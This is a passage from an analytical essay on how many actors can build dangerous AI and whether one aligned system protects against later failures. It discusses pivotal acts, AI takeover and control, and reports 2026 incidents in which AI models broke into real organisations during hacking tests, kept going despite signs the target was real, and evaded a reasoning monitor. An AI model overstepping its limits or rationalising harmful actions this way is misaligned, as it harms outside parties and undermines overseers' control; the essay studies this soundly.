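| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 1.0 year | $0.4 billion |

In every row, organisations with $1 million can eventually do what only the leader can do today, and the price of staying at the frontier has risen at least fourfold. If the 60-fold figure were correct, regulators who had planned around the threefold figure would have about three years less than they expected.

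The example covers only the final training run. Developers use more computing power for experiments than for final runs, and they also need skilled staff and good data. A follower can avoid many, but not all, failed experiments by copying what worked. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which are behind the leaders, still spend much more on experiments than on final training runs. Fewer organisations can therefore build such a model than can pay for its final training run.

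Developers charge for using a model by the token, and the catch-up analysis finds that the price per token for a given level of ability has fallen around 80-fold a year on a weighted average and 37-fold at the median. But newer models often use many more tokens before they answer. The analysis cites Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who measured the cost of reaching a given test score and found that it fell only 5-fold to 10-fold a year. For someone who wants a model to carry out a long attack, the cost of the whole task matters more than the price per token.

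### Copying a model's outputs

A follower can avoid part of the training cost through distillation, which is training one model on another's outputs. In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that distillation could be equivalent to having several times as much computing power, but probably not ten times as much. The language model Olmo 3 matched or beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, though distillation was only one of the techniques its developers used.

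Distilling a model, which means training another model on its outputs, doesn't take much data. Researchers can distil DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with around 4 billion tokens. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its model Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens.

Smaller copies perform worse. On a mathematics competition, R1 scored 80 per cent, a copy nearly as large scored 73 per cent, and one about 25 times smaller scored 29 per cent. Copies may also do better on tests than on other work, because their developers choose which outputs to train on. For reasoning and long tasks, a developer probably still has to train the model by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing.

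Distillation needs a stronger model to copy, so it mainly increases the number of actors who can reach a level of capability that already exists. A leading developer can therefore slow its followers by limiting who uses its best system. If it kept a dangerous model entirely to itself, rivals would have no outputs to copy, but they could still copy the idea once they knew it worked. For example, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one.

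### Stealing the weights

An actor can get a frontier model by stealing its weights. The thief needs enough chips to run the model, but none of the money, staff or experiments that went into building it. Pilz and colleagues name rival companies, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

Each additional developer gives thieves another target. In Scher's example, a thief has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding against one large project. If that project is split into three smaller ones, the chance against each falls to 33 per cent, but the chance of at least one success rises to about 70 per cent (1 − 0.67^3). For three projects to be as safe as one, the chance against each would have to fall below 21 per cent.

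Scher's calculation assumes that the three thefts are independent and that the three projects have equally capable models. If the same trick works either on all the companies or on none, the chance of at least one theft is only 33 per cent. If the companies' defences differ, the weakest matter most. Chances of 60, 20 and 20 per cent still average 33 per cent, but the chance of at least one theft rises to 74 per cent. Stealing a model a year behind the leader's would do less harm than stealing the leader's.

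Hadshar and Davidson think a single project would be harder to steal from, since it would have more money and access to government security. But it would be a more attractive target, and attackers might start earlier, before its defences were ready. A very large project might have more weak points than several small ones, because it would have more staff and buildings. They conclude that the overall effect on theft is unclear. A merger would probably do more to keep out ordinary criminals than to keep out China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended project and would have more reason to try.

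Someone who steals a model could remove its safeguards and would be unlikely to report problems. If the model is capable enough, the theft therefore adds an actor who may be less careful than any developer.

### What keeps the frontier small

Five large technology firms own more than two thirds of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The industry's investment in AI equipment is approaching $1 trillion a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and their closest rivals may take a much larger share of the world's computing power within a few years, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

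However, a tenfold advantage in computing does not give a developer a very long lead. Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing would be about eight months behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by a similar margin, an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The match may be partly coincidence, because Chinese companies also copy the leaders. Luong (2026) argues in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US government commission on China, that publishing models openly also helps Chinese developers stay near the frontier despite having fewer chips, because many users improve and adapt the models.

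Chinese developers have fewer chips partly because American export controls restrict sales of the most advanced ones to China, but smugglers get around the controls. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a third of China's total computing power, though the true number could be between 290,000 and 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, which suggests that many of the chips came that way. Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. The controls therefore make frontier models more expensive for Chinese developers, but do not prevent them from building models with capabilities that the leaders surpassed some time ago.

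Electricity and construction time limit every developer. The power needed to train the largest models more than doubles each year. A one-gigawatt data centre, which uses roughly as much power as a million American homes, takes about two years to build. An organisation that decided today to compete at the frontier would first need to find a site, a power supply and hundreds of thousands of chips.

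These limits hinder developers trying to reach the frontier much more than those trying to reach a fixed level of capability. By December 2025, the largest data centre could have trained more than twenty models on the scale of GPT-4 each month. A chip shortage that stops a newcomer from matching the current leaders may barely slow one trying to match the leaders of three years ago.

The leaders may also reach a limit on how fast they can scale up training. The computing power used in the largest training runs has grown fivefold a year, while the computing power of newly sold chips has grown only 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If both trends continued, the largest run's share of new computing power would double each year, which could not last long. Once growth in the leaders' spending slowed, followers could catch up more easily, unless the leaders had bought most of the available chips.

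Mergers would cut the number of frontier developers, but not the number that could reach a fixed level of capability. Hadshar and Davidson note that combining several companies' chips could speed up the leader, though they think extra bureaucracy might cancel this out. A faster leader would produce stronger models for others to copy or steal.

### Whether critical attempts rise or fall

The number of frontier developers could fall over the next few years while the number of critical attempts rises. A company with more computing power can train more models and run them in more settings, so three companies might make more attempts in 2028 than five do now.

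After one developer builds a model that could cause an irreversible catastrophe, each developer that builds another adds to the risk. Suppose the first such model costs $1 billion to train. Two years later, an equally capable model would cost $111 million if better methods divided the cost by three each year, or $28 million if they divided it by six. Yudkowsky predicted that five other actors would be able to build one after two years, but many more than five could pay for the training at either price. The need for skills, experiments and chips would reduce the number of capable actors, and theft would increase it.

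The risk then depends on how many followers go ahead and how dangerous each attempt is. Suppose three organisations can afford the $1 billion model, and the number rises tenfold with each tenfold fall in price. After two years, 27 could afford it at the threefold rate and 108 at the sixfold rate. If all of them built one using a method that others had already used safely, each might add an independent risk of only 0.1 per cent. The cumulative risk would be 3 per cent with 27 developers and 10 per cent with 108. If they were careless and each added 1 per cent, it would be 24 or 66 per cent. Most organisations that can afford a model do not build one, so the real numbers would probably be lower, but the example shows why uncertainty about the rate matters so much.

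Critical attempts by followers would become rarer only if the ability needed for a catastrophe rose faster than costs fell. This could happen if, for example, defenders used better AI to protect computer networks, so that a system that could have taken over in 2028 could no longer do so in 2030. Suppose that each year stronger defences tripled the computing a dangerous system needs, while better methods cut it sixfold. The cost of a critical attempt would halve every year, and more actors could make one. If defences raised the requirement tenfold instead, the cost would rise by two thirds each year, and only the richest developers could keep up. Researchers have roughly measured how fast costs fall, but nobody has measured how fast defences raise the ability needed for a catastrophe. That speed depends on how long the leaders stay ahead and whether they use the time to strengthen everyone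 else's defences.

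## Whether one aligned success protects against later failures

Cheaper training is much less dangerous if an earlier success has protected the world against later failures. If one aligned system could keep everyone safe permanently, only the attempts before it would add to the cumulative risk. Otherwise, each new developer adds some risk, even if the first developer's system was aligned.

Suppose each critical attempt ends in catastrophe with probability p, and each attempt that goes well has a chance c of ending the danger permanently. If attempts continue until there is either a catastrophe or permanent protection, the chance that the catastrophe comes first is

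cumulative risk = p / [p + (1 − p)c]

| Chance that a success ends the danger (c) | Cumulative risk if p is 5% | Cumulative risk if p is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 84% | 50% |
| 5% | 51% | 17% |
| 20% | 21% | 5% |
| 100% | 5% | 1% |

Even a modest chance of protection greatly reduces the cumulative risk over a long series of attempts. When p and c are both small, doubling c helps about as much as halving p. If both are 5 per cent, either change cuts the cumulative risk from 51 to about 34 per cent. The formula assumes that attempts are independent and protection is permanent, so it understates the risk if later systems can overcome the defences that an earlier one built.

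A developer with an aligned system could protect the world in four ways. It could stop other developers from building dangerous systems, for instance by destroying their chips. It could strengthen defences so that a later misaligned system's takeover attempt would fail. It could share its alignment method, which would lower p for everyone who adopted it. Or it could produce evidence that persuades governments to restrict dangerous development. Unlike stopping rivals by force, shared methods and evidence help only if other people act on them.

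### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky thinks that one aligned system would protect against later failures only if it took drastic action. In point 6 of "AGI Ruin" he argues that developers have to align a system that can perform a pivotal act, a very large task that prevents anyone else from building a misaligned AI that destroys the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. He does not advocate this. He thinks that people won't discuss any of the real options politically, so he uses an example that slightly overstates the power the system would need.

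In point 7, Yudkowsky argues that there is no weak pivotal act, meaning one that a system too weak to be dangerous could perform. Developers cannot stop their rivals today, because the rivals are about as capable and do not want to stop. A system that could stop them would therefore have to find methods its developers could not have found themselves. To burn the world's chips, for example, it would need to build microscopic machines and find hardware almost everywhere, which would also give it the means to kill people. His example of a weak act is having GPT-4 post well-reasoned scientific arguments on Twitter, which he thinks might improve public debate but would not stop a rival company six months later or an open-source group a year later.

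He compares a system capable of a pivotal act to a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only while its design keeps it from melting down. Developers could not practise the act, because failed attempts to destroy other people's chips would be noticed. They would have to train the system on safer, cheaper tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over to the act.

Yudkowsky in effect argues that p, a system's risk of causing catastrophe, and c, its chance of ending the danger, rise together. Suppose each weak system has a 1 per cent risk and a 1 per cent chance of ending the danger, while a strong one has a 20 per cent risk but would certainly end it. A long series of weak systems then carries a 50 per cent cumulative risk, so running the strong one is safer. But if several modest measures could raise each weak system's chance of ending the danger to 5 per cent, the cumulative risk would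 fall to 17 per cent, and using the strong system for a pivotal act would be the worse choice.

Yudkowsky's main evidence that no weak pivotal act exists is that people have looked for one without success. The argument about equally capable rivals is convincing when one company tries to stop another, but weaker when a government does, because governments can already close data centres without AI. They would have to be willing to do so, and his critics are more hopeful than he is that they would be.

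### Critch's objection

AI researcher Andrew Critch objected to plans of this kind in his essay *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, published in April 2022, shortly before "AGI Ruin". He was responding to an argument he had heard from dozens of people, that the first group to build a safe AGI should use it to shut down all other projects by force. The methods he lists are hacking into competitors' computers, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them and threatening them.

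Critch agrees that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system. He denies that the first group to build AGI would have to deal with this alone. He thinks a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities well before it has AGI. It could show these to influential outsiders who had thought them impossible, and they could then help bring in regulation.

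He also thinks that even planning a pivotal act does harm. A company with such a plan needs staff who will tolerate hostility towards the rest of the world, so other institutions will not trust it. As it grows, its members will begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. If it builds a powerful system, it will be under pressure to use the system quickly, before competitors can defend themselves. Rivals who learn of the plan through departing staff will fear for their property and perhaps their lives, and take more risks to get ahead.

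Critch offers no data for these predictions, but the prediction about rivals fits the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. In that model, enmity measures how bad a team thinks a rival's victory would be, and companies that expect a winner to sabotage them have good reason for more enmity. With five teams of unknown ability and the model's skill setting at 2, increasing enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the chance of disaster from 20 to 60 per cent.

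Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, in case an AI escapes onto the internet or a country builds one recklessly. But he objects to AI companies planning to build and use these tools. An AI that carried out or even designed such an attack might also be deceiving its developers.

Readers' objections to *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* were mostly political. One reader cited gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, as evidence that demonstrating a danger does not make governments act. Another asked what a company would do after destroying the world's chips, since every government would then treat it as an enemy. Several thought that supporters of pivotal acts expected no outside help, rather than overlooking it as Critch claimed.

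In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (June 2022), Critch agreed that humanity needs to make a large change of direction, but rejected making it through a single act by one person, institution or AI system. His example is an "AI immune system" that many institutions could build together. The whole internet would become much more secure, and a network of pulse devices would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running rogue AI.

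Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because it is vague. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, what would happen to countries that refused, and what would keep the people in charge friendly to everyone else. These are fair questions that Critch's outline does not answer. But a treaty between governments could at least give the people it affects some say in the answers, unlike a company acting in secret.

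Another commenter distinguished two meanings of "safer": an action can be less likely to cause harm, or less likely to be followed by harm. When American regulators blocked COVID-19 tests early in the pandemic, they prevented any harm that bad tests might have done, but the lack of testing did far more harm. Similarly, a developer that refuses to interfere with others makes its own system safer without making the world safer from the next system. The commenter suggested a gentler pivotal act, in which a developer uses AGI to create very fast simulations of the best human thinkers, who would watch AI projects worldwide and intervene only where necessary. A third participant put the chance that a planned pivotal act would be the solution at only about 2 to 5 per cent. That participant preferred many small changes, and expected AI abilities to improve fairly smoothly, which would leave time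 for those changes to work.

### One good project or one bad one

In the comments on Hadshar and Davidson's post, Scher and Davidson debate the other three kinds of protection. Scher thinks attack is easier than defence, so an aligned system built three months before a misaligned one would help little. Davidson thinks "one good apple saves the bunch", at least until AI becomes superhuman and can design world-ending weapons.

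Rose Hadshar also argued, against Scher, that more projects mean more attempts at solving alignment, so she is not convinced that going from one project to two or three is harmful. She worries more about a misaligned system with no rivals than about one in a world with powerful aligned systems.

Davidson expects the world to be safer with five projects, two of which have solved alignment, than with a single project that has a 40 per cent chance of solving it. Suppose a lone project is always safe if aligned and always fatal if not, so that its risk is 60 per cent. The world with five projects has three misaligned systems, so it is safer only if the aligned ones can contain all three more than 40 per cent of the time. If the three contests were independent, the aligned side would have to win each with a probability above 74 per cent. Someone who shares Scher's view of attack and defence would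 expect a much lower probability.

Scher and Davidson also disagreed about whether customers would reward a company for solving alignment. Scher compared alignment to a company's environmental record, which has a small effect on what people buy. Davidson answered that, unlike a clean environmental record, an AI that is not working against its customers benefits them personally. Scher replied that a system hiding its true aims would behave well in everyday use, so customers would notice no difference. He also expects that fewer than 500 people, perhaps none, could check a technical proof that one company's systems are aligned. Davidson thinks the public could rely on a regulator that had checked the proof, as people already do with many products.

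Scher later said he had become somewhat more pessimistic after several companies released models that told obvious lies and many people, himself included, used them anyway because they were more capable. Someone on Davidson's side of the exchange later commented that they still favoured two projects over one, but that growing worry about racing also led them to favour two over six.

Evidence that standard training produces power-seeking systems might spread more easily than a secret method, since a company can publish it without helping its competitors build better products. Davidson thinks such evidence would change the behaviour of engineers, executives, regulators and open-source projects. Scher would call it centralised control if governments then stopped other companies from scaling up. He thought voluntary caution by companies would gain one to three years before other developers reached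 the same level.

The attack on Hugging Face is a partial test. About eleven weeks after the company announced the breach, six American companies signed the voluntary White House accord, though the attack may not have been the main reason they signed. The agents also weren't seeking power, so stronger evidence might produce a stronger response.

### Attack and defence in computer security

The offence-defence balance compares the resources needed to cause harm with a technology to those needed to prevent it. It can vary between technologies and over time. Computer security offers the most direct evidence about AI, and some of it favours defenders. In the August 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, an American military research agency, automated defence systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152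 per task. Once a program's owner has repaired a flaw, attackers can no longer use it there, so defenders with better models could in principle remove flaws faster than attackers find them.

But the repair has to reach every user, and until then it can show attackers where to look, as with GLM-5.3's attacks on Firefox. A company that updates its software automatically may be vulnerable for hours, and a hospital with old equipment for years. An aligned system could shorten the delay by writing and testing repairs, but it could not make owners replace machines that no longer receive updates.

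Better software also wouldn't prevent threats against people, which Scher thinks could be enough to seize power. In a discussion of Critch's essay, one reader argued that aligned systems could deter extortion by committing to severe retaliation, and that good monitoring might expose a plot before anyone received a threat. The same reader admitted that the first safe project might fall behind less cautious ones, because safety takes time and money.

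### Attack and defence in biology

Biology looks worse for defenders. In 2017 a Canadian team revealed that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, from mail-order DNA for about $100,000, while defending the world against a new virus costs billions of dollars. The team were experts, though, and horsepox is not known to be dangerous to people.

Defence is also slow. Moderna designed its COVID-19 vaccine within days of Chinese scientists publishing the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. By the end of the year, the official death toll was about 1.8 million. An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only days, because trials and manufacturing took most of the year. An aligned system would have to speed those up.

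Some defences do not depend on knowing which virus an attacker will use. Governments can stockpile good masks and install air filters, and companies that make DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences. These work best when in place before an attack, so a leading developer could help most by promoting them early. An attacker with its own equipment for making DNA could avoid the order checks, but not the masks or filters.

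Scher thinks defenders would have to succeed against many technologies at once. He expects superintelligent systems to compress about a hundred years of technological progress into five, and he lists engineered microbes and microscopic robots among the possible dangers. If ten such technologies appeared and defenders had an independent 95 per cent chance of stopping each, they would have only a 60 per cent chance of stopping all ten. To have a 90 per cent chance of stopping all ten, they would need about a 99 per cent chance against each.

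The arithmetic is correct, but the risks from different technologies are probably not independent. Close monitoring of laboratories, for example, would protect against several technologies at once. The harms in Scher's historical examples are also less severe than those in his conclusion. He notes that assassins have killed about 8 per cent of American presidents in office, which suggests that determined attackers often reach their targets, but none of those killings threatened the country's survival. The evidence supports the narrower claim that defenders in some fields need months or years of preparation, while attackers may need much less.

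### How long a leader stays ahead

Epoch AI counts 17 changes of leader on its index of general ability from February 2024 to June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, which is shorter than Scher's three months and much shorter than the six months in Yudkowsky's example.

The index may understate real leads because it ranks released models, and a company could be further ahead with a model it uses only internally. A company can also lose first place to a slightly better model and still have its aligned system and most of its ability to defend others.

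Leads could also become much longer if AI systems took over AI research, since the first company to automate it might improve its models faster than its rivals could. Hadshar and Davidson worry that such a company could gain a decisive strategic advantage. They suggest requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, or to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best. They think such rules, if governments implemented them well, could make a decisive advantage very unlikely, though the leader would still be hugely powerful.

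A leader also has to use part of its lead for its own safety work. If it is seven weeks ahead and tests its new system for four weeks, it has three left to help anyone else. The commenter who distinguished two meanings of "safer" expects careful projects to be slower than careless ones, and so opposes any extra step that is not essential to alignment. Hadshar and Davidson instead conclude that a larger lead lets a developer slow down at the most dangerous stage, between human-level AI and superintelligence.

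The leading companies would have more time if they acted together, because the relevant lead would then be their joint lead over everyone else. In early 2026 they were about four months ahead of the best open-weight models. That would be enough time to repair a great deal of software and perhaps to warn governments, but not to run a vaccine programme like the one in 2020. It is also much less than the one to three years that Scher thought voluntary caution might gain, so a delay that long would require the developers of open models to hold back as well.

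## Whether later attempts become safer

Rivals can learn from a leader's mistakes even if the leader has too little time to defend anyone else. Nobody would learn from a catastrophe that ended everything, so the lessons have to come from smaller failures. For such a failure to make a rival's next critical attempt safer, somebody has to notice it, tell people outside the company and work out the cause. The cause must also apply to the rival's systems, and the rival has to act on what it learns. If these five conditions are independent and each has an 80 per cent chance of being met, the rival benefits about 33 per cent of the time. If four have a 95 per cent chance and one has a 20 per cent chance, it benefits about 16 per cent of the time.

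A developer with thousands of agents running may not notice what one of them did. If it does, it may have legal reasons to say little. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, points out that a candid report shows what failed and what engineers knew at the time, which could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps another developer. A full explanation might also reveal valuable training methods. Even if a rival learns what went wrong, it may be building a more capable model that fails in a different way, and a company in a close race may put off a remedy that takes time.

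### Failing and trying again

Many alignment researchers have become more optimistic because they expect to get several tries. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks alignment is easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and still recover. He does not expect any new model to gain a decisive strategic advantage, since new models are expensive to build, improve slowly during training and have so far been only somewhat better than their predecessors. If he is right, developers have not yet made a critical attempt, where failure would be unrecoverable, and can learn from every failure.

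Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, makes the narrower claim that developers can adjust their safeguards step by step as models improve. Researchers also deliberately train small misaligned models, called "model organisms", and test whether a safety method detects or corrects the misalignment. Every developer can then study failures without waiting for an accident.

Sam Bowman, also at Anthropic, describes a full procedure in *Putting up Bumpers*. A developer trains a model, then checks it for misalignment with several largely independent methods, such as examining its internal workings and trying to provoke bad behaviour. If a check finds a problem, the developer looks for the cause, goes back to an earlier stage of training and tries again. The developer also monitors the model after release and shares general lessons with other developers and governments. Bowman thinks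 that about half a dozen good checks would catch any dangerously misaligned model of roughly human-expert ability. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale with Claude 3.7. Checks during training showed the model cheating on programming tasks, and the company partly corrected this.

Bowman also warns that each retry gives a misaligned model another chance to pass the checks. Suppose the checks miss 2 per cent of misaligned models and the developer retrains until a model passes. If half of all training runs produce an aligned model, about 2 per cent of the models that pass are misaligned. If only one run in twenty does, 28 per cent are. A developer therefore has reason to trust its final model less if it needed many retries. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent checks might repeat the cycle thousands of times without much harm, but a developer with only two or three checks might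 be misled after a handful of cycles.

### Whether lessons from weaker systems apply

Leike himself says that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode", because no model is really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that looks for weaknesses in its alignment methods, thinks the crucial problem will be supervising systems smarter than their supervisors. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects many current methods to stop working at that point, although supervision with the help of weaker AI has gone better than he expected. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says one reason is that once a system becomes more powerful than people, it can do many more things, including hiding its actions, and its developers will not have seen how it behaves with those options.

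Bowman expects his own procedure to become unreliable at about the same point. Systems much better than people at reasoning about AI safety might get around the checks in ways no human tester would have tried. He hopes developers will by then have expert-level AI systems to speed up safety research, but this only works if those systems are aligned.

These researchers share Yudkowsky's doubt about methods that have worked only on weaker systems, so they are closer to him than the word "optimist" suggests. They differ from him mainly in expecting AI to approach the dangerous level slowly and gradually, and to provide useful help on the way. If automated research let one company's models improve very suddenly, Garriga-Alonso's argument would be much weaker, because the last recoverable failure might involve a system far weaker than the next one.

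Lessons about a model's surroundings should carry over to later models better than lessons about its motives. Disconnecting tests from the internet gives some protection whatever model a company tests, though a very capable model may find another way out. Even if the company learns why one model cheated, the next one may cheat for a different reason.

For later attempts to become safer, developers also have to use what they learn from earlier ones. Greenblatt thinks that the risk from misalignment depends heavily on how hard people try to reduce it, and that international coordination and large investments in safety could bring it down to 7 per cent. The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies will not make their systems safe enough without regulation.

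### What developers learned in 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for similar incidents. In 141,006 test runs, Anthropic found that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during hacking exercises since April, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but its testing contractor, the security firm Irregular, had left the connection open by mistake. Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it could reach had noticed the break-ins.

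In four runs of one exercise, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target. In another exercise, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's database. A third model, built for internal research, scanned about 9,000 targets after it failed to reach the intended one, and broke into one company's application.

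Google's Gemini had already broken into three companies in May, also during a test by Irregular. It guessed a password in one case and used login details from public records in the other two, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Irregular says it told all the affected laboratories about the problem in late July. Google confirmed the incident only on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* reported it. The company said it had no need to announce the incident, because Gemini had stopped in each case and its safety checks had worked as intended. By then, Meta had disclosed its own case in a test by Irregular, which it said involved neither an escape from a secure testing space nor an advanced attack.

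| Incident in 2026 | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the developer disclosed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | September |
| Three Claude models enter three organisations | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| Gemini enters three companies | May | By late July | 18 September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
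| A Claude model sends police a false tip | 18 July | Late September | October |

OpenAI's disclosure came too late to prevent the break-ins at Anthropic and Google, but it led Anthropic to find its own. Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the first day of its search, told Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, and published its findings three days later. Irregular said in September that it had corrected all the known faults weeks earlier. Any developer that hired Irregular after the repair was probably safer as a result. This is the nearest thing in the 2026 record to one company avoiding a failure because of another's, though nobody can identify a particular test that would otherwise have gone wrong.

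Other tests continued much as before. The UK AI Security Institute left Mythos 5 running for three days without live supervision from 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic also missed problems in its own laboratories. According to Hoefer, one of its models filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website in May and August, because a practice version of the form had failed to load. Two of the July cases had also begun when a model could not reach its practice target and looked for a substitute. Anthropic had searched only its hacking tests in July, so people running other kinds of test apparently did not learn the lesson in time.

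Delays like these are common. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* counts about 30 accounts of unauthorised actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October, about half of which affected an outside party. The writer, who co-founded a security company, estimates that the true number is above 80. According to the article, OpenAI told Australia about a break-in to the country's Medicare portal 84 days after it happened. Google took about four months to confirm the Gemini incident.

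### A diagnosis that changed

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had repeatedly written in their recorded reasoning that they were in a simulation, and Anthropic inferred that they believed it. A rival that trusted this account would have checked its network connections without changing how it trained its models.

In September Anthropic largely withdrew the explanation. Its researchers had rerun the models from points in the original records with the evidence changed. When they made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies shown single pieces of evidence without the rest of the record were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that its models had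 interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote.

The quick disclosure warned other companies early but gave them an incomplete diagnosis. The later analysis was better but took more than a month, and it ended without establishing a single cause in training. Anthropic did find that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning, which another developer could try.

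Anthropic's pre-release checks of Mythos 5 had not revealed misalignment this severe. Bowman had written that thorough testing could probably have caught every natural case of misalignment seen up to then. That may still be true, since Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. But a developer has to think of the right test before an accident happens, and Anthropic did not.

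The company has since built tests modelled on its own and other companies' incidents, including part of the Hugging Face attack. In a copy of the Mythos 5 situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. This suggests a developer can make later models safer in a specific way. However, the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly this time, that they were in a simulation, so they might behave better or worse on the real internet than in the test.

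Anthropic also ran its monitoring tools on the old records. The new tools that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. Another tool, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly classified the environment as simulated, based on the model's reasoning. This happened even though Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight. Bowman and Amodei worry about much more capable systems that evade checks deliberately.

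### How developers share what they learn

In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2023, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The exchanges are mostly confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well they work. In July 2026, though, a public announcement prompted Anthropic's search, and the contractor told the affected laboratories about the faulty tests.

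Incident-reporting laws have gaps. According to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, California officials said that the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European Union, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation or require developers to share lessons routinely with one another. GovAI recommends extending reporting duties to near misses and to failures during training, testing and internal use. It also suggests trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly, which addresses the problem Hoefer describes.

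The American government moved quickly in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. The White House's new Super Intelligence Force said developers must report incidents immediately and put a senior defence official in charge of designing the process. On 16 October, three federal agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, published ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). The document introduces the term "control incident" for significant actions that nobody instructed an agent to take and that breach the limits its operator set. It also defines near misses and asks companies to report both to government centres, but The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that this sharing is voluntary. NIST, the standards institute, also plans a community where organisations can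 exchange lessons, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

On 28 October, at an online meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot*, participants would first agree on common categories of incident and then work out how to exchange information securely. The meeting followed a September declaration that called for shared reporting of serious incidents. The United States and China, where the companies with the most advanced models are based, have not signed the declaration, according to The Independent Singapore's *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*.

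Wong takes aviation as a model because its investigators study near misses as well as crashes. In the United States, pilots and air traffic controllers have reported safety problems confidentially to NASA since 1976. NASA does not regulate airlines, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which does, usually waives penalties for unintentional mistakes that people report promptly. AI companies have no comparable protection for candid reports. Airlines also fly the same types of aircraft for decades, so a lesson about a faulty part stays useful for years, but AI developers replace their leading models every few months.

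Nuclear power shows how a warning can fail to reach the people who need it. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no serious damage. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged his employer to warn other plants, but it had not done so by 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake and part of the reactor core melted. American utilities then founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect plants and spread lessons, and operators worldwide set up a similar association after the Chernobyl disaster. The utilities mostly served separate regions and did not compete for customers, and they knew that one more accident could threaten every plant. AI companies may share that fear, but they also gain customers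 when a rival has problems.

### Newcomers, copied flaws and false confidence

Unless a new developer learns about other developers' failures, it will not start at the lower level of risk they have reached. Published findings help, such as the full Mythos 5 record that Anthropic released for others to study, but a careless newcomer may never read them.

Reporting systems also concentrate on large developers. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) argue for independent reporting that covers open models and the agents people build with them. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that publicly available models on local computers could power a worm, a program that copies itself between machines. The worm changed its strategy as it spread. If a group with no link to a frontier developer had a near miss like this, the leading companies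 might never hear about it.

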